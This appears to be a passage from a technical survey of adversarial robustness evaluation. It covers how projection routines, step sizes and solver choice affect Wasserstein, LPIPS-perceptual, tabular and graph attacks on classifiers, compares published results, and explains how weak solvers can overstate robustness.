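| Original | 82% | 82% | 81% | 94% |
| Larger | 70% | 55% | 23% | 88% |
| Larger, with l2 direction | 35% | 20% | 9% | 39% |

### Why larger steps compensate for a crude projection

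The two groups' explanations largely fit together, though they seem to blame different parts of the original attack. In projected Sinkhorn, the penalty for ignoring a proposed change grows with the square of its size, while the reward for spreading brightness does not depend on the step. In a uniformly bright image, having every pixel swap 10% of its brightness with a neighbour lowers the entropy term by about 0.0003 at the MNIST weight of 1/1,000.

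| Brightness moved by the step | Penalty for ignoring the step |
|---|---|
| 0.1% of the total | 0.000001 |
| 1% | 0.0001 |
| 10% | 0.01 |

For the smallest step, the swaps improve the solver's objective far more than the proposed change does, and they use up the allowed transport that the change would need. The projection then returns a point near the original image, and the next step starts from there. For the largest step, the penalty outweighs the reward, and the projection keeps most of the change.

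This fits what Wu and colleagues found. Their PGD with projected Sinkhorn needed steps of 0.1 or 1.0 to make progress. A step of 1.0 gave a stronger attack on the first batch of images but caused numerical overflow on later ones, so they reported results for 0.1. If an MNIST image has a total brightness of 100, a step of 0.1 changes each pixel by 0.1% of the total, compared with the 6% limit that Hu and colleagues chose. The larger steps used by Hu and colleagues therefore probably reduced the projection error without changing the entropy term. They also had numerical problems at step sizes above 0.08.

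The l2 direction probably helps for another reason. The sign step changes every pixel equally, including pixels that hardly affect the loss, and moving all that brightness uses up the budget. An l2 step concentrates on the pixels that affect the loss most, which should help even with an exact projection. PGD over plans also kept the relative sizes of the gradient's entries, so part of its advantage over projected Sinkhorn may come from the step direction.

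Neither group reports testing both projection routines with the same steps on the same images, so we can't separate the effect of the projection from that of the steps. The results for the adversarially trained MNIST network suggest that better steps don't fully make up for a Sinkhorn projection. Hu and colleagues' attack left the network with 39% accuracy at a scaled budget of 100, or about 0.13 after dividing by 784 pixels, while Wu and colleagues' attack left it with 1.1% at the smaller budget of 0.1. However, the two groups probably scored the network slightly differently, because Hu and colleagues' figures start at 100%, while Wu and colleagues measured 97.3% without an attack.

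### Budgets in different units

That conversion works for MNIST because its images have one channel. For colour images, Wong et al. and Wu et al. measure Wasserstein distance relative to the brightness of the whole image. Hu et al. scale each colour channel to sum to 1, add the three channels' distances and multiply the result by the number of pixels.

If the three channels are equally bright, a scaled budget of 100 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to about 0.033 in the other groups' units, or 0.011 if the pixel count includes all three channels. Frank-Wolfe left the earlier robust network with 41.2% accuracy at a much smaller budget of 0.005, so the 20% accuracy in the table above doesn't show that this attack is stronger.

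The distance between pixels can differ too. Levine and Feizi add the horizontal and vertical distances, so moving one unit of brightness to a diagonal neighbour counts as 2, compared with 1.41 under the Euclidean distance that Wong and colleagues use. Levine and Feizi developed the first certified defence for this threat model and divided their certified budgets by √2 to make them valid for the Euclidean version. They also tested the defence with the original Sinkhorn attack, so the accuracies they measured may be much too high, but the certificates don't depend on any attack.

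### Retraining with stronger attacks

Wu and colleagues also trained new networks with Frank-Wolfe and compared them with the earlier networks trained with projected Sinkhorn. The test budgets in the table are 0.005 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for MNIST, and the Sinkhorn column gives the lower of the results from two entropy weights.

| Network | No attack | Projected Sinkhorn | Exact projection | Frank-Wolfe |
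|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained with Sinkhorn | 81.7% | 81.0% | 42.2% | 41.2% |
| CIFAR-10, trained with Frank-Wolfe | 82.6% | 80.1% | 56.8% | 62.6% |
| MNIST, trained with Sinkhorn | 97.3% | 86.5% | 0.6% | 39.6% |
| MNIST, trained with Frank-Wolfe | 95.8% | 86.8% | 59.7% | 66.8% |

The old and new networks show almost no difference in accuracy under projected Sinkhorn, but they differ by 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 59 on MNIST under PGD with exact projection. At a budget of 0.1, PGD with exact projection reduces the old MNIST network to 1.1% accuracy, making it less robust than an ordinary network, which keeps 63.4%. Projected Sinkhorn gives 95.0% and 96.5% for the same two networks. Wu and colleagues suggest that the old network overfitted to the attack used in its training, much as networks trained on FGSM do.

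The training budget changed along with the solver. Wong and colleagues let the budget grow during each attack, from 0.1 to as much as 2.1 on MNIST and from 0.01 to 0.38 on CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues trained at fixed budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.005 on CIFAR-10. The old CIFAR-10 network had therefore trained only at budgets at least twice as large as the one in this test.

Hu and colleagues also retrained with their stronger attack. At a scaled budget of 100, their new CIFAR-10 network kept 52% accuracy under that attack, compared with 20% for the old network. On MNIST, the figures were 81% and 39%. But the new CIFAR-10 network's accuracy stayed at 43% as the scaled budget rose from 200 to 1,600. Such a large increase should cause more errors, so the attack had probably stopped making progress.

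### Later Wasserstein attacks

The original attack remained in use after 2020. *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2022) generated its Wasserstein examples with the settings of Wong and colleagues, a budget of 0.1 and up to 400 steps.

Wegel, Assion and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness*, made the search problem much smaller by using Levine and Feizi's flow representation, which records only how much brightness passes between adjacent pixels. Brightness that travels three pixels appears in three flows. The smallest possible sum of absolute flows equals the Wasserstein distance when the distance between two pixels is the sum of their horizontal and vertical distances. An MNIST image needs only 1,512 flows, and the allowed set becomes an l1 ball with the extra condition that no pixel may fall below zero.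 In what Wegel and colleagues describe as first experiments, with at most 30 steps for each attack, their attack was about 160 times faster than the original but needed perturbations about 1.2 times as large. Since the original attack was itself weak, this is a considerable loss of strength.

An exact formula for the distance doesn't guarantee an exact projection. Wang, Xiong and Lou (2023), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data*, attacked classifiers of heart recordings, where the running-total formula gives the exact distance. Their projection routine reduces the distance by gradient descent until the recording is within budget, so it may not find the nearest point. They therefore clip the change to an l-infinity limit before projecting. As they loosened this limit with the Wasserstein budget fixed, the attack's success rate rose, then levelled off or fell.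 A looser limit only adds to the allowed set, so any fall must come from the solver. They also concluded that the larger space made it harder for the projection to find a good solution.

Some later work uses the same name for a different threat model, in which the budget limits the change to a whole dataset instead of each image, so the attacker can change some images a lot and leave others alone. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) collects candidate changes from existing attacks, including Auto-PGD, and divides the shared budget among the inputs. In *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023), the projection would require an optimal matching between the original and altered test sets. The experiments save computation by matching each image with its own altered version. This can overestimate the distance but not underestimate it, so the altered test set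 stays within the budget but may not use all of it.

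## What happens when the distance is measured by a neural network?

Wu and colleagues could compute an exact projection for Wasserstein budgets, but nobody has one for learned perceptual distances, which use a neural network to estimate how different two images look. Attacks that use these distances have to approximate the projection or do without it. In one test, four such attacks on the same network with the same budget had success rates ranging from 38.5% to 100%.

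### How LPIPS compares images

The best-known learned distance is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018. Like the Wasserstein distance, it handles small shifts better than lp distances do. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), cropping two pixels from an image and resizing it gave an LPIPS of 0.074, while an attack with an l-infinity budget of 8/255 gave an average of 0.067.

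Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, turned LPIPS into a threat model. They compute the distance as follows:

1. They run both images through a fixed network and record the activations, which are the outputs of its internal layers. They usually use AlexNet, an early image classifier, and record five layers.
2. At each position in a layer, they scale the list of activations to length 1.
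3. They divide each layer's activations by the square root of the number of positions, so that large layers don't dominate.
4. They join the results into one long list, φ(x).
5. The distance between images x and z is ‖φ(x) − φ(z)‖₂.

The standard version also weights the activations, using numbers learned from human judgements, and squares the distance (*From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, 2026). The figures of 0.074 and 0.067 probably come from that version, so they aren't comparable with Laidlaw and colleagues' budget of 0.5.

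### Why there is no projection formula

As a toy example of the difficulty, suppose an image has two neighbouring pixels, a and b, and the network has a single activation, the contrast |a − b|. The original image is (0.7, 0.3), so its contrast is 0.4. With a budget of 0.1, the attacker may submit any image with a contrast between 0.3 and 0.5.

The mirror image (0.3, 0.7) is allowed because its contrast is also 0.4. But the point halfway between the two, (0.5, 0.5), has no contrast and is not allowed, so the set of allowed points is not convex. The nearest allowed point isn't always unique, since (0.65, 0.35) and (0.35, 0.65) are equally close to (0.5, 0.5).

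A real network has far more activations. In *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, AlexNet produces 31,872 for a 64-by-64 image. This many activations rule out most mirror images of this kind, but nothing guarantees that the remaining set is convex. A projection formula would also have to invert several non-linear layers to get from activations back to pixels.

### Perceptual PGD

Laidlaw and colleagues' version of PGD has to approximate both the step and the projection. For the step, it treats the loss and the activations as linear near the current image and solves

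maximise g · δ over all steps δ with ‖Jδ‖₂ ≤ η

The best step is proportional to (JᵀJ)⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of the loss and J is the matrix of how fast each activation changes with each pixel. This step moves further in directions that barely affect the distance. If J were the identity matrix, it would be the ordinary l2 step. JᵀJ is too large to invert, so the attack approximates the step with five iterations of the conjugate gradient method, which only requires multiplying JᵀJ by vectors.

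If the new image is over budget, the attack uses one of two projection routines. Bisection moves back along the straight line to the original image until the distance equals the budget. Newton's method starts from the proposed image z and repeats

z ← z − (d(z) − ε + 0.01) · h/‖h‖₂²

where d(z) is the distance from the original and h is its gradient. The 0.01 is a small overshoot that helps the routine finish inside the set, usually after two or three rounds.

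In the toy example, suppose PGD steps to (0.8, 0.7), which has a contrast of only 0.1. Bisection returns (0.733, 0.433), discarding two-thirds of the change. If we ignore the overshoot, Newton's method returns (0.9, 0.6), which restores the contrast to 0.3 but keeps the increase in total brightness, since brightness doesn't count towards this distance. This is the allowed image nearest to (0.8, 0.7). With a real network, h changes along the way, so neither method is exact.

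Laidlaw and colleagues tested perceptual PGD and the Lagrangian attack (described below) on one network trained on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The table gives the network's accuracy under each attack.

| Attack | Network that measures the distance | Bisection | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual PGD | The network under attack | 43.3% | 49.7% |
| Perceptual PGD | AlexNet | 45.2% | 28.7% |
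| Lagrangian | The network under attack | 39.6% | 53.8% |
| Lagrangian | AlexNet | 4.2% | 2.4% |

The choice of routine changed accuracy by up to 16.5 percentage points, and neither routine was always better. Even for the Lagrangian attack, which projects only once, at the end, the choice changed accuracy by 14.2 points in one case. The paper is inconsistent about which routine is its default, but its main results are close to the figures for Newton's method.

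A similar problem arises in *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (2025), where the classifier's input is a compact code for a signal and the budget limits how much the signal itself can change. Measuring that change requires running another network, so the attack follows each PGD step with small gradient steps that reduce any excess change until it is within the budget.

### The Lagrangian attacks

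The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA) replaces the constraint with a penalty:

maximise L − λ · max(0, d(z) − ε)

Here L is a margin loss like Carlini and Wagner's, which is positive once a wrong class has the highest score. The penalty grows in proportion to the excess distance, unlike the squared penalty described earlier, so a large enough λ keeps the best point within the budget.

The attack starts with λ at 0.01 and makes five runs of gradient steps, multiplying λ by ten after each run that ends over budget. Before each step, it estimates how quickly the distance changes in the chosen direction and sets the step length accordingly. If the final image is still over budget, the attack projects it back within the budget.

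The table shows results at a budget of 0.5, with AlexNet measuring the distance. Perceptual training means adversarial training with a faster version of LPA.

| Network | No attack | Perceptual PGD | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100, l2 adversarial training | 75.3% | 22.0% | 0.5% |
| ImageNet-100, perceptual training | 75.7% | 31.1% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-10, perceptual training | 71.6% | 26.6% | 9.8% |
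| CIFAR-10, manifold regularisation | 72.1% | 8.7% | 9.1% |

Perceptual training appears to improve ImageNet-100 accuracy by nine points over l2 training when the attack is perceptual PGD, but the difference is about one point under LPA. Perceptual PGD found slightly more errors than LPA on the last network, which uses a non-adversarial defence, so LPA isn't always stronger. Unequal computation doesn't explain LPA's advantage, because both attacks take roughly 1,000 passes per image at the settings Laidlaw and colleagues used.

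The faster version, Fast-LPA, makes a single run in which λ rises from 1 to 10 and omits the final projection. Some of its images therefore exceed the budget, so Laidlaw and colleagues use it only for training. The missing projection still changes the threat model during training. On CIFAR-10, networks trained without projection at a budget of 0.4 behaved much like networks trained with projection at a budget of 0.5.

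### Visible changes within the budget

The strength of the solver can also affect how visible the changes are. Laidlaw and colleagues showed people an original image and an altered one for a second each and asked whether the two were the same. At a budget of 0.5, people noticed a difference in 9% of the pairs from perceptual PGD and 27% of those from LPA. People also reported a difference in 4.1% of identical pairs.

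LPA may use more of the budget, or it may find visible changes that LPIPS underestimates. The second explanation is plausible because perceptual distances can also be attacked. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) describes using PGD-like attacks to alter a reference image slightly so that a metric wrongly ranks which of two other images is more similar to it.

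LPIPS based on AlexNet had a correlation of 0.94 with human judgements across the attacks in the study. But this doesn't show that it would match them as well for a stronger solver, which could be better at finding the metric's mistakes.

### A general-purpose constrained solver

Liang and colleagues instead adapted a general solver called PyGRANSO to create PWCF (PyGRANSO with constraint-folding). PWCF needs no projection, only a loss and constraints that have gradients almost everywhere. At each step, it estimates the curvature of the problem from earlier gradients, chooses a direction that balances raising the loss against reducing the constraint violation, and searches along that direction for a suitable step size.

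The pixel limits alone would overwhelm such a solver, because a 224-by-224 colour image has 301,056 of them. Constraint-folding combines them into one:

√( sum of the squared violations ) ≤ 0

For example, pixel values of 1.03, −0.04 and 0.5 violate the limits by 0.03, 0.04 and 0, so the folded violation is 0.05. It reaches zero only when every pixel is valid. The perceptual distance remains a separate constraint, so the solver has two constraints in total.

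Liang and colleagues also cap the loss, because otherwise the solver may keep raising it and make little progress towards the allowed set. They cap the margin loss at 0.01, because any positive margin means a wrong label. They cap cross-entropy at the natural logarithm of the number of classes, about 4.6 for 100 classes. Above that value, the correct class has a probability below 1/100, so some other class must have a higher probability.

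To avoid poor local maxima, PWCF makes short runs from ten random starting points and continues only the most promising one. It stops when the total constraint violation and an estimate of how far the point is from being stationary both fall below chosen tolerances, usually 0.01. A point is stationary when no small allowed change would improve the loss. If PWCF reaches its iteration limit first, the user can judge from these two values whether more steps might help. As with the Frank-Wolfe gap, meeting both tolerances doesn't prove that the attack found the worst case.

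### Four solvers at a budget of 0.5

Liang and colleagues compared PWCF with the three earlier attacks on all 5,000 ImageNet-100 validation images. They used a network that Laidlaw and colleagues had trained perceptually with AlexNet. They counted an attack as successful only if its final image both fooled the network and satisfied the constraints.

| Solver | Success, margin loss | Outside the set, margin loss | Success, cross-entropy | Outside the set, cross-entropy |
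|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual PGD | 38.5% | 0% | 25.5% | 5.4% |
| Fast-LPA | 56.8% | 41.6% | 3.5% | 73.8% |
| LPA | 97.0% | 0% | 80.5% | 0% |
| PWCF | 100% | 0% | 93.6% | 0.6% |

PWCF's perfect score means that the network's true robust accuracy at this budget is zero, so the optimisation gap is known, which is rare. With the margin loss, LPA failed on 3% of the images and perceptual PGD failed on 61.5%. The choice of loss also changed PWCF's lead over LPA, which was 3 percentage points with the margin loss and 13.1 with cross-entropy.

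Fast-LPA's result is a poor measure of how well it finds errors, because the attack has no final projection and 41.6% of its images broke the constraints. Projecting those images might have turned some of them into valid successes.

The figure for perceptual PGD also needs caution. Laidlaw and colleagues reported 31.1% accuracy under this attack on what appears to be the same network at the same budget, so it succeeded on well over half of the images. A different projection routine or different settings could explain the discrepancy. The two groups' results for LPA are much closer.

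Liang and colleagues, who developed PWCF, ran this comparison themselves and don't appear to have given the solvers equal computing budgets. Under lp distances, PWCF was about ten times slower than Auto-PGD at attacks with a fixed perturbation budget, although it was often faster than FAB at finding the smallest adversarial change. Liang and colleagues suggest using PWCF for evaluation but not for training.

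A budget of 0.5 is also too large to compare models well. PWCF found an adversarial example far below this budget for each of 85 sampled images. When the true accuracy is zero, the test can rank solvers but can't rank robust models. Ranking models would require using smaller budgets or comparing the smallest distances.

### Combining solvers under lp budgets

PWCF adds much less under lp distances, where PGD has good projections. The next table gives robust accuracies under the strongest single combination of solver and loss, under Auto-PGD with both losses, and under Auto-PGD and PWCF together.

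| Dataset and budget | Best single attack | Auto-PGD, both losses | Auto-PGD and PWCF, both losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l1, 12 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, l2, 0.5 | 81.02% | 80.92% | 80.77% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 0.03 | 67.71% | 67.33% | 67.26% |
| ImageNet-100, l2, 4.7 | 42.44% | 40.86% | 40.46% |
| ImageNet-100, l-infinity, 0.016 | 46.78% | 45.20% | 45.12% |

In the four cases where accuracy was above zero, combining all the attacks lowered it more than any single attack did. Liang and colleagues conclude that an evaluation needs diverse solvers. However, most of the gain came from running Auto-PGD with two losses, and adding PWCF lowered accuracy by at most another 0.4 points.

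A general solver's results also depend on its settings. With cross-entropy loss, PWCF reduced accuracy on the CIFAR-10 l-infinity network only from 90.81% to 88.71%, probably because the loss and the constraint were on very different scales. With the margin loss, it reduced accuracy to 68.20%. *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond lp Metrics* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2022) had reported 72.8% with an earlier version of PWCF, the same type of loss and apparently the same network and budget.

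### A distance designed for projection

*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) instead introduces projected displacement, a distance whose allowed sets are always convex. It measures how far a change moves an image towards images of other classes.

For ImageNet, they choose 50 representative training images from each of the other classes. The direction u from the original image x to one of these images, t, is an unsafe direction. The size of a change δ is

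D(δ) = the maximum over all t of max(0, δ · u) / ( ½‖t − x‖₂ )

Moving halfway towards another class's image therefore gives a size of at least 1. Suppose the original image is (0.5, 0.5) and the only image from another class is (0.9, 0.5). With a budget of 1, the first pixel can rise by at most 0.2, but it can fall, and the second pixel can change in either direction, by any amount within the pixel limits.

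Each unsafe direction sets one flat boundary, and the allowed set contains every change that crosses none of them. A simple formula gives the projection onto a single boundary. For the whole set, Muthukumar and colleagues offer a fast routine that shrinks the change until it fits and a slower one that repeatedly projects onto the boundary the change exceeds most.

They describe the slower routine as exact, but in general it isn't, because it doesn't store the displacement from each projection as Dykstra's algorithm does. Suppose the limits are δ₁ ≤ 0.1 and δ₁ + δ₂ ≤ 0.2, and PGD proposes (0.3, 0.2). The routine moves to (0.15, 0.05) and then to (0.1, 0.05), where it stops. The nearest allowed change is (0.1, 0.1). Dykstra's algorithm would converge to this point because the set of allowed changes is convex, which is generally not true of the set defined by an LPIPS limit.

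Projected displacement separates some harmless changes from harmful ones much better than l-infinity does. For a photograph of a lionfish, replacing the image with one from another class has a projected displacement of 3.30, while adding heavy Gaussian noise has one of 0.51. The l-infinity sizes of these changes are almost the same, at 0.90 and 0.88. But snow has a projected displacement of 2.53 and extra brightness 1.41, so a budget of 1 excludes both, even though Muthukumar and colleagues classify them as label-preserving.

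For their robustness test, Muthukumar and colleagues ran standard AutoAttack with an l-infinity budget of 16/255 and used the convenient projection only on the finished images, to bring them into the smaller set. The accuracy of all six ImageNet models rose, in one case from 4% to 17%. Some increase is expected because the attacker has fewer options, but some may also arise because the attack never searched within the new limits. In the l1 experiments by Shirian and colleagues, clipping finished examples was far less effective than respecting the cap throughout the attack. Muthukumar and colleagues acknowledge that adapted attacks often reduce accuracy further, and they invite others to develop them.

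### What a convenient distance leaves out

Using a convex set with an easy projection can reduce the optimisation gap, but the attack may then test changes that matter less. Projected displacement ignores any change that points away from the chosen images, however visible it is. Muthukumar and colleagues say it can't replace a perceptual distance, because it isn't designed to rank harmless changes by how different they look.

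The set of images allowed by an LPIPS bound is harder to search, but Laidlaw and colleagues argue that it covers many kinds of attack. Their best perceptually trained ImageNet-100 network kept 32.5% accuracy against a combination of l-infinity, l2, compression, warping and recolouring attacks, none of which it had seen in training. A network trained against l2 attacks kept 12.3%.

Liang and colleagues doubt that this robustness extends to new kinds of perturbation. They found that perceptual attacks often produce patterns similar to those of l2 attacks, and that both perceptually trained and l2-trained networks fell to 0% accuracy under l1 attacks with a budget of 1,200. But the l1 result is weak evidence, because their own solver fooled a perceptually trained network with an average l1 change of only 408. A budget of 1,200 may have been too large to reveal any difference between the two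 kinds of network.

Some distances lie between these extremes. *Frame the adversary* (2026) limits δᵀMδ, where M is a matrix that weights changes in some directions more than others. The allowed set is an ellipsoid, and projection onto it is unique and depends on a single multiplier. For very small changes, squared LPIPS is approximately δᵀJᵀJδ, so an ellipsoid could approximate the set allowed by an LPIPS limit. The approximation may fail for larger changes, so an evaluator would have to check each finished image with LPIPS itself.

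Other attacks use simpler perceptual measures. *DASH* (2025) uses SSIM, an older formula that compares local brightness, contrast and structure, though it notes that LPIPS agrees better with human perception.

An evaluator can also search an lp set and measure LPIPS afterwards, as Shirian and colleagues did for their l1 attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50. Capping the change to each coordinate at 4/255 lowered the median LPIPS of Auto-PGD's examples by about 68%, although they caution that this doesn't prove people can't see the changes. Adversarial examples that fall within an LPIPS budget also count as successes under that budget, so a standard PGD run can tighten the bound on perceptual robustness without a perceptual projection.

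## Do the same problems arise for tables, graphs and text?

The same problems arise and are often worse. Images suit PGD because a pixel can take almost any value, so a small step usually leads to another valid image. A loan application, a citation network or a sentence can't change by arbitrarily small amounts, so the attacker has to make the input valid again, either during the search or at the end. Different ways of doing this can give very different results.

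### Records that must obey rules

Each row of a table is a record, and each column is a feature. Suppose a record contains two whole-number parts and their total, (2, 3, 5), and a PGD step produces (2.4, 3.1, 5.2), where the total is wrong. Recomputing the total gives (2.4, 3.1, 5.5), while the nearest point at which the parts add up is (2.3, 3.0, 5.3). Neither is a valid record, because the parts must be whole numbers. Rounding the parts and recomputing the total undoes the step and returns the original record.

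*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of rule. Some features can't change, some have upper and lower limits, some must be whole numbers or categories, and some depend on other features. In its phishing data, for example, a hostname can't be longer than the web address that contains it. Such rules can make the allowed set non-convex, so an exact projection may be infeasible.

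Most gradient attacks on tables adapt methods developed for images. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, puts the number at 13 out of 19. One of the adapted attacks, constrained PGD (CPGD), adds the rules to the loss:

loss to maximise = classification loss − sum of the penalties for broken rules

Each penalty is zero when the record satisfies its rule and otherwise measures how far the record is from satisfying it. As with other penalty methods, the search can end at a record that fools the model but breaks a rule.

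Simonetto and colleagues' own attack, CAPGD, keeps these penalties and takes its momentum and step-size rule from Auto-PGD. After every step, it also repairs the record by recomputing each feature that a rule defines as a formula of other features. The attack starts once from the original record and once from a random point. The repair comes after the projection onto the l2 budget, so it can push the record back over the budget. A final check therefore accepts only records that the model misclassifies, that satisfy every rule and that stay within the budget. Anything else counts as a correct classification.

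The repair matters only for some data. Without it, one credit-scoring network's accuracy under attack rose from 6.3% to 30.4%, but accuracies on the phishing data hardly changed. The phishing rules are inequalities and if-then statements, which the repair doesn't enforce.

### Gradient attacks and search attacks on tables

Simonetto and colleagues compared CAPGD with MOEVA, a genetic algorithm that needs no gradients. MOEVA keeps a population of altered records, recombines and randomly changes them, and favors those that the model mislabels, that differ little from the originals, and that break few rules. They also combined the two attacks in the Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA), which runs MOEVA only on records where CAPGD fails.

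The experiments covered four datasets and five network designs, with an l2 budget of 0.5. The table gives robust accuracy for six of the 20 combinations, along with running times. The figures cover one class per dataset, such as phishing addresses or rejected loans.

| Data and network | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA | Time, CAPGD | Time, MOEVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, TabTransformer | 93.6% | 91.9% | 10.9% | 18.2% | 8.9% | 1 s | 75 s |
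| Phishing, STG | 93.3% | 93.3% | 72.6% | 58.2% | 58.0% | 2 s | 90 s |
| Credit, VIME | 67.0% | 67.0% | 2.6% | 24.1% | 2.4% | 1 s | 49 s |
| Hospital survival, TabNet | 79.7% | 76.0% | 10.2% | 13.9% | 5.3% | 5 s | 77 s |
| Botnet traffic, VIME | 95.1% | 95.1% | 95.1% | 40.8% | 40.8% | 4 s | 107 s |
| Botnet traffic, TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7 s | 157 s |

Across all 20 combinations, CAPGD reduced accuracy more than MOEVA in ten, MOEVA reduced it more in eight, and they tied in two. The two attacks used different amounts of compute, since CAPGD takes ten steps from each of two starting points, while MOEVA generates 100 new records in each of 100 rounds, or 10,000 in total. On the botnet data, which has 360 rules, no gradient attack found a valid error, so an evaluator who used only gradient attacks would have judged TabNet almost perfectly robust when its true robust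 accuracy is zero.

The 81-point difference between CPGD and CAPGD on the first network may be due in large part to CPGD's settings. Its published schedule starts with a step of a tenth of the budget and, in a ten-step run, divides the step size by ten after each step. If each step is as long as its nominal size, all ten together cover only about 11% of the budget. A longer run with a slower decay might have narrowed the difference considerably.

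The search attack can also stop too early. On the botnet data, a network called RLN kept 94.0% accuracy under CAA with 100 rounds of search, 24.1% with 200 rounds and 0% with 1,000. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), a benchmark of more than 200 models by the same team, uses 100 rounds. It lists what appears to be the same network at 94.1% and the adversarially trained version at 97.1%. This three-point difference could greatly understate the benefit of adversarial training, because the ordinary network's accuracy falls to zero when the search runs longer.

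In other cases, measured accuracy rose when the perturbation budget increased, which can't happen to true worst-case accuracy. One credit-scoring network had 38.5% accuracy at a budget of 1 and 48.9% at a budget of 5, so the second figure is at least 10.4 points too high.

TabularBench also shows why the attack has to take the rules into account. For models with ordinary training, Simonetto and colleagues found no relation between accuracy under attacks that ignore the rules and accuracy under attacks that respect them. They describe all their malware classifiers as completely robust. But those classifiers use 24,222 features, most of which appear in every rule, so the attack may have failed, as it did at first on the botnet data.

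A weak solver has even led researchers to a wrong conclusion about the data rules. Sheatsley and colleagues found valid adversarial records for at most 60.0% of inputs and argued that the rules make models more robust. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of rules with a version of PGD designed for tables, then adjusted the results with a SAT solver, a program that finds values satisfying logical conditions. Its success rate was 87.6%. The two attacks limit the size of the change in different ways, so the solver may not explain the whole difference, but the earlier result no longer supports Sheatsley and colleagues' claim.

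*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) applies CAPGD and CAA to pretrained models for tables. It also includes a control that leaves the inputs unchanged, which shows how many errors the model makes without an attack.

### PGD on graphs

A graph consists of nodes connected by edges, such as papers connected by citations in a citation network. A graph neural network can predict each paper's topic from that paper's features and those of its neighbours. The attacker may add or remove a limited number of edges. Each edge is either present or absent, so the attacker cannot change it by a small amount.

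Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, made PGD work by relaxing the problem. They give each possible edge a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the attacker flips it, adding a missing edge or removing an existing one. The numbers must add up to no more than the budget. After each gradient step, the projection is

new value = old value − μ, clipped to the range from 0 to 1

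Bisection finds μ in the same way as it finds λ in the l1 projection.

Suppose a gradient step gives four possible flips the values 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the budget is one flip. With μ = 0.3, the projection returns 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0. The attack treats these values as probabilities and samples graphs from them. A sampled graph has a 24% chance of containing neither of the first two flips and a 24% chance of containing both, which would be one flip over the budget. The attack therefore samples many graphs and keeps the most damaging one within the budget.

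This final sampling adds a source of error that image attacks don't have. PGD may find a high loss at a point with 0.6 of one edge and 0.4 of another, but the two real graphs, each with only one of those edges, may both have a lower loss. A weak attack result can therefore come from the search, the sampling or the model's robustness.

### Memory and loss functions

The number of possible edges in a graph grows with the square of the number of nodes. PubMed, a citation network with 19,717 nodes, has about 194 million possible edges, and an attack that stores all of them needs around 20 gigabytes of memory. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) introduces PR-BCD, an attack that updates only a random block of edges at a time, keeps the promising ones and replaces the rest. PR-BCD performed about as well as full PGD on small graphs and could attack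 all the nodes of a graph with 2.5 million nodes at once.

They also found that cross-entropy is a poor loss for graphs. All the nodes of a graph share one attack budget, whereas each image has its own. Cross-entropy keeps rising as the model becomes more certain of a wrong label, so the attack wastes flips on nodes that the model already misclassifies. A loss that levels off on both sides of the decision boundary could double the attack's strength.

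The best loss also depended on the solver. When Geisler and colleagues dropped misclassified nodes from the loss, a greedy attack became more than 200% stronger, but PGD barely improved. Once PGD had caused a node to be misclassified, that node no longer contributed to the gradient. The projection then reduced the flips that had caused the error, and the node could be classified correctly again. Using the same loss for two solvers may therefore favour one of them.

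In *EvA*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) avoid the relaxation by running a genetic algorithm directly on lists of flipped edges. They argue that a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to one edge, while a complete flip, or two flips together, can have the opposite effect. EvA reduced accuracy by about 11% more on average than the best earlier attack. Larger populations and more rounds made EvA stronger, whereas extra steps and larger blocks hardly helped PR-BCD, so a comparison at a small compute budget could understate EvA's advantage.

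### Limits on each node

A limit on the total number of edge flips still lets the attacker rewire some nodes completely. In the citation network Cora-ML, a budget of 5% of the edges allows 798 flips, but the average node has fewer than six edges. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) therefore also limits the changes at each node, usually to half its number of edges.

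These limits make the projection much harder. Each edge counts towards the limits of two nodes, so the limits interact, and searching for one number is no longer enough. Gosch and colleagues' attack, LR-BCD, replaces the exact projection with a greedy rule. The rule goes through the proposed flips from highest value to lowest and accepts as much of each as the remaining limits allow.

The greedy rule can miss better combinations. Suppose each node allows one flip, the total budget is two, and the proposed flips are A–B with a value of 0.9, and A–C and B–D with values of 0.8 each. In the final rounding, where each flip counts as one, the rule accepts A–B and then rejects the other two. Choosing A–C and B–D would give a total value of 1.6.

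Greedy selection is sometimes exact. In *Attack by Unlearning* (2026), the attacker adds new nodes, and each limit applies to one row of a table of possible edges. The rows don't interact, so keeping the largest values in each row gives the exact projection.

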